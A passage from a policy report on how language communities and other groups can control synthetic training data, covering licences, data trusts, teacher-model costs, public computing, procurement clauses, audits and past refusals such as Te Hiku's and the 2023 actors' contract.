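The licence has so far covered only a few, mostly small datasets. Tarkowski counted one, a Kenyan collection of Dholuo speech whose contributors chose the licence in workshops. Mozilla's data-sharing platform lists at least three more from early 2026. The Institute of African Digital Humanities' *Mada Narratives* (2026) contains 17 oral narratives from Cameroon, and Amara Hub's *DataTrust Africa* (2026) contains about 350 radio clips from Uganda. The third, the Institute of African Digital Humanities' *Bulu-TTS-Dataset 1.0* (2026), adds a ban on re-sharing the data, although the licence was designed for sharing.

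Its terms are also hard to interpret. Okorie and Omino write that African users may sell products based on the data, but only outside Africa and other developing countries, while Tarkowski finds no general restriction on commercial use in the text. A Kenyan start-up that wanted to sell a Dholuo app in Kenya would need legal advice before starting. In April 2026, Chinese companies fell into the lighter tier, although they make many of the leading open-weight models.

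The South African company Lelapa AI set different terms. In *The Esethu Framework*, Rajab, Aremu and colleagues (2025) describe a licence that is free for research and for African businesses, while other commercial users pay a fee that must fund more data. They tried it on ten hours of isiXhosa speech from eight speakers and projected growth to 893 hours within a year. That projection is hard to reconcile with their assumptions. Monthly income starts at 1 per cent of the original cost and grows by 20 per cent a quarter, so a year's income comes to about 16 per cent of that cost. This would pay for 1.6 more hours if the cost of recording stayed the same.

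### Whether a licence reaches generated data

The Nwulite Obodo licence requires users to share "Adapted Material" on the same terms. CIPIT's *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License* summarises this as material derived from the original and modified in a way that requires the owner's permission. The licence therefore covers synthetic data only if generating it required permission. If a developer puts a folk tale into a prompt and the model returns a light rewrite, the rewrite probably copies enough of the wording to need permission. If the model instead writes a new question about a festival mentioned in the tale, the question probably doesn't need permission, because copyright protects wording and not facts.

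The wheelchair users would have the same problem. They own the wording of their 200 descriptions, but nobody can own the fact that some people push themselves backwards with their feet. A carmaker could read the descriptions and hire someone to write new ones.

The finished images are even harder to protect. In the United States they probably carry no copyright, like a language model's unedited answers, though the group might have a thin copyright in its selection of images. The European Union has a separate right for databases, but its Court of Justice held in 2004 that this right protects investment in obtaining existing material, not in creating new material. New Zealand law protects computer-generated works and treats whoever made the necessary arrangements as the author, so a community there may own the output if it runs the generator itself but might not if it sends its seeds to a company.

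A community's best protection is therefore to keep the seeds private and share them only under a contract. The contract should explicitly cover generated data, require the developer to impose the same terms on anyone who receives that data, and give the community a right to demand deletion. Okorie and Omino concede that owners who use a public licence may be unable even to trace the people who break it. They suggest that governments set and enforce a standard for developers.

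More licences also make it harder to combine small datasets. Van Gassen (2026), in *Open but Incompatible*, audited more than twenty families of African language data and found that even data under two common Creative Commons licences cannot be merged and published as one dataset. A small language may have only a few collections, so incompatible terms could hurt its own developers most.

### Data trusts and cooperatives

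Someone has to negotiate these contracts and sue if a developer breaks them. In a data trust, trustees hold rights over data and have a duty to use them for the beneficiaries. In a data cooperative, the members own the organisation and vote on its decisions. Either one can negotiate for people who could not bargain effectively alone. The ODI's British examples include the Liverpool Civic Data Cooperative, which involves people in decisions about access to health data, and an effort to set up a data trust in Brixham.

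Both institutions usually start from people's rights over their own records. No one has such rights over an invented patient's record, so a trust for synthetic data would need to hold the seeds, the contracts or the generator. It would also need paid staff. Te Hiku Media's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2022) explains that its small team cannot respond to every request and gives priority to Indigenous communities.

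### Choosing a teacher model

The price of the teacher model barely matters for a small dataset. Suppose a community wants 20,000 texts of 500 tokens each, or 10 million tokens in total. A commercial service that charged $10 per million tokens would cost $100. Renting processors to run a 70-billion-parameter open-weight model would cost about $18, at the speed and price used earlier for REWIRE. Checking the texts would cost about $3,300 either way, at the pay and speed assumed for the wheelchair users' images. The community should therefore choose between the commercial service and the open-weight model on grounds other than price.

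| | Commercial service | Open-weight model run locally | Model the community trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low, with no equipment to buy | Low if rented, higher if bought | Affordable for narrow tasks, prohibitive for a large general model |
| Quality | Usually best | Good in large languages, uneven in small ones | Can be very good at one task |
| Privacy | Seeds go to the company | Seeds stay on local machines | Seeds and recordings stay local |
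| Freedom to refuse | The company can change the model or end access | Nobody can withdraw the downloaded copy | The community can also refuse to release the model |

Commercial models have an advantage in small languages because companies have trained them on what the speakers wrote. Adjovi, Mitra and Eiselen (2026), in *Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data*, observe that African communities contributed data to these models but can reach the resulting knowledge only through commercial APIs. They tested ways to extract that knowledge in Hausa and Fongbe through prompting. A community that wanted to train a model on the results would probably need to check whether the company's terms allow this.

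A model run locally needs enough memory for its parameters. Each parameter takes half a byte when compressed to 4 bits, so a 7-billion-parameter model needs 3.5 gigabytes plus working space. *Māori Data Sovereignty in AI Development*, a University of Waikato report, found that the 7-billion version of Llama 2 used 5 to 6 gigabytes, which fits on an old gaming card. Further training took 13 to 14 gigabytes and required a newer 24-gigabyte card. Qwen3-32B, one of the two teachers for *K2-Horizon*, needs about 16 gigabytes when similarly compressed, so it should just fit on the 24-gigabyte card. OpenAI designed GPT-OSS-120B, the other teacher, to run on a single 80-gigabyte processor.

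The Waikato results were poor. Before further training, Llama 2 understood some Māori but always answered in English. Afterwards it answered in Māori, but in one reply it got stuck repeating the word "momo". The models were old and current ones are much better, but the report shows how hard it is to find independent training data. The team lacked Māori questions and answers, so it ran part of the GPT-written Alpaca dataset through Google Translate. A native speaker judged such translations poor. A project about Māori sovereignty therefore trained its model partly on text written by one American company's model and translated by another's.

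A community can do better by training a model for one narrow task. Telkom University's *Māori Text-to-Speech Model Spurns Big Tech's Values* (2026), reprinted from *IEEE Spectrum*, describes a synthetic voice for the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect. Te Taka Keegan, a professor at Waikato, and his student Kingsley Eng built it from 7 hours and 45 minutes of recordings of one speaker, Ngaringi Katipa. They paid her from a Google grant that came without conditions. The voice had a word error rate of 6.78 per cent. When 68 fluent speakers tried to tell it from Katipa's real voice, they were right 65 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

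This voice could also be a teacher model, producing speech to train transcription software as Dimagi's did. The voice software runs offline, so no company can switch it off. Keegan has not released it publicly and is discussing its guardianship with Katipa's three iwi. The voice belongs to Katipa under ordinary intellectual property law, but Keegan thinks Māori would regard it as the collective's. He hopes to build full language models for individual iwi in the same way. Those models would need far more text, so a voice trained on eight hours of speech is weak evidence that a small community can build a language model.

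### Computers, money and staff

Almost no community can afford to train a large general model. The Waikato report notes that Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on 16,000 NVIDIA H100 processors, which cost $25,000 to $30,000 each at the time. That is $400 million to $480 million for the processors alone.

Several governments now share computers with people who could not buy them. In 2025, India awarded the start-up Sarvam six months' use of 4,096 H100s, about a quarter of Meta's number, to build a model for Indian languages. Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened the same year, has 5,448 processors for researchers. The American NAIRR pilot gives academics and educators computing time, much of it donated by companies, and the European Union's AI Factories offer it to small businesses. By comparison, xAI's Colossus had about 200,000 processors in 2025.

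These programmes narrow the gap between large and medium-sized developers, but Sarvam, not the speakers of Indian languages, decides what goes into its model. Most of the programmes also choose recipients from among researchers, companies and public bodies, so forty wheelchair users would probably have to apply through a university.

A community that only wants to generate data needs very little of this capacity. The EU's entry-level grants offered up to 5,000 GPU-hours when they began, enough for a 70-billion-parameter teacher to generate more than 5 billion tokens. Long-term money for staff is scarcer. Te Hiku had raised $15 million by 2022 (Mahelona, *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages*, 2022), and the New Zealand government has been a major supporter. RNZ describes a seven-year grant for Papa Reo that started in 2020 and is therefore due to end around 2027. MBIE's *Te Reo Irirangi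 o Te Hiku o Te Ika* lists another grant of NZ$999,999 over two years from October 2023. A Wellington company has donated one year of hosting and computing power for the Waikato voice.

Public-interest funds are also small compared with company budgets. Current AI, a partnership of governments, foundations and companies, started in 2025 with commitments of $400 million. Meta's capital spending that year was about $72 billion, or roughly $400 million every two days. Sharing staff may help more than competing on size. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research (2026) describes the Huniki Federation, a network of small technology companies that use local knowledge of languages to build models for particular tasks.

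### Purchasing rules and audits

A city that buys buses with automatic braking can give wheelchair users power over the manufacturer that they lack on their own. The contract could let them reject synthetic scenes before training, require the manufacturer to record which scenes it used, and allow an auditor to inspect the record. If the manufacturer used a scene they had rejected, the city could withhold payment.

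Before it trains a model, a developer can replace 20,000 rejected texts for a few dollars plus the cost of checking the new ones, so it has little excuse to keep them. Once it has trained a model on them, it may have to train again, and will resist much harder. Cheap synthetic data weakens a community's refusal to supply data, but it also makes it easier for a developer to accept the community's rejection of synthetic texts.

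Governments already set conditions on training data when they buy AI. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to bar suppliers from using non-public agency data, or outputs from it, to train commercial models without the agency's explicit consent. A community would want a similar rule, but here the agency holds the veto. Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab* describes a slightly closer example, in which a New Zealand government lab made the Kaitiakitanga licence its default for cultural content and embeds the terms in each file so that they don't get lost.

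A purchaser's influence depends on how much it buys. A manufacturer might give up one city's order rather than change its data, but it would find it harder to turn down thirty cities that required the same clause. Complex clauses could favour large suppliers with legal departments over the newcomers that a city might want to encourage.

Auditors produce evidence, but someone else has to act on it. Since 2023 New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish the results of an independent bias audit, but it does not require them to stop using a tool that does badly. When Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in 2024, they found audit reports from only 18, though some of the others may not have used such tools. The British project PHAWM is developing ways for affected people to do audits themselves, and the Worker's Algorithmic Observatory helps drivers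 pool data about how platforms such as Uber set their pay. Neither can make a developer change a dataset, but a city could write their findings into a contract.

The instruments differ in whether they reduce large firms' market power, developers' decision power over data, or both.

| Instrument | What it can reduce | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Community licence | Decision power, and some market power if it favours local firms | Seldom binds people who never agreed to it |
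| Data trust or cooperative | Decision power | Needs paid staff and something developers want |
| Commercial teacher | Neither | The supplier sets the terms |
| Open-weight teacher | Both, in part | Better versions depend on the publisher |
| Community-trained model | Both, for narrow tasks | Too expensive for general models |
| Public computing and funds | Market power | Awards can end, and few go to communities |
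| Purchasing rules | Decision power | The buyer may not enforce them |
| Audits | Neither, without a penalty | Developers can ignore the result |

### Refusals that held

No published case seems to show a developer discarding a synthetic dataset because the people it depicted had a right to reject it. The closest examples involve human-made material or groups with unusual bargaining power.

Te Hiku kept control of its archive by refusing to sell the recordings to companies, but it could not decide whether foreign companies would offer its language. According to the *IEEE Spectrum* article, ChatGPT and Claude now write fluent standard Māori, having learned from text and audio that companies collected without permission. Dialects may be different, because much less of them is online.

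Copyright owners can have a dataset withdrawn. JW300, a large collection of parallel texts in hundreds of languages, came from the website of the Jehovah's Witnesses. Van Gassen recounts that the public repository OPUS removed it after a legal audit confirmed that it broke the site's terms. The speakers of those languages had no say in its collection or removal, and some of them lost one of the few large sources of text for building translation tools.

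Community groups have also won terms from a public agency. The Hawaiʻi Tourism Authority's *Community Victory* (2026) presents a programme in east Maui as a success in securing Hawaiian intellectual property. Two of the groups involved had planned to interview families about local stories and traditional place names. A city could use the same kind of agreement to settle who owns a community's seeds, although the material in Maui was not for training AI.

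Hollywood actors have come closest to imposing binding rules on how companies use synthetic material. After a strike of nearly four months in 2023, their union won a contract that generally requires studios to get an actor's consent before creating a digital replica. A studio that wants to use a wholly synthetic performer in place of an actor must notify the union and give it a chance to bargain, but the union has no veto. The union had elected leaders and members whose work the studios could not yet replace, though it did not own the computers or the models. Few of the communities in these projects have those advantages.
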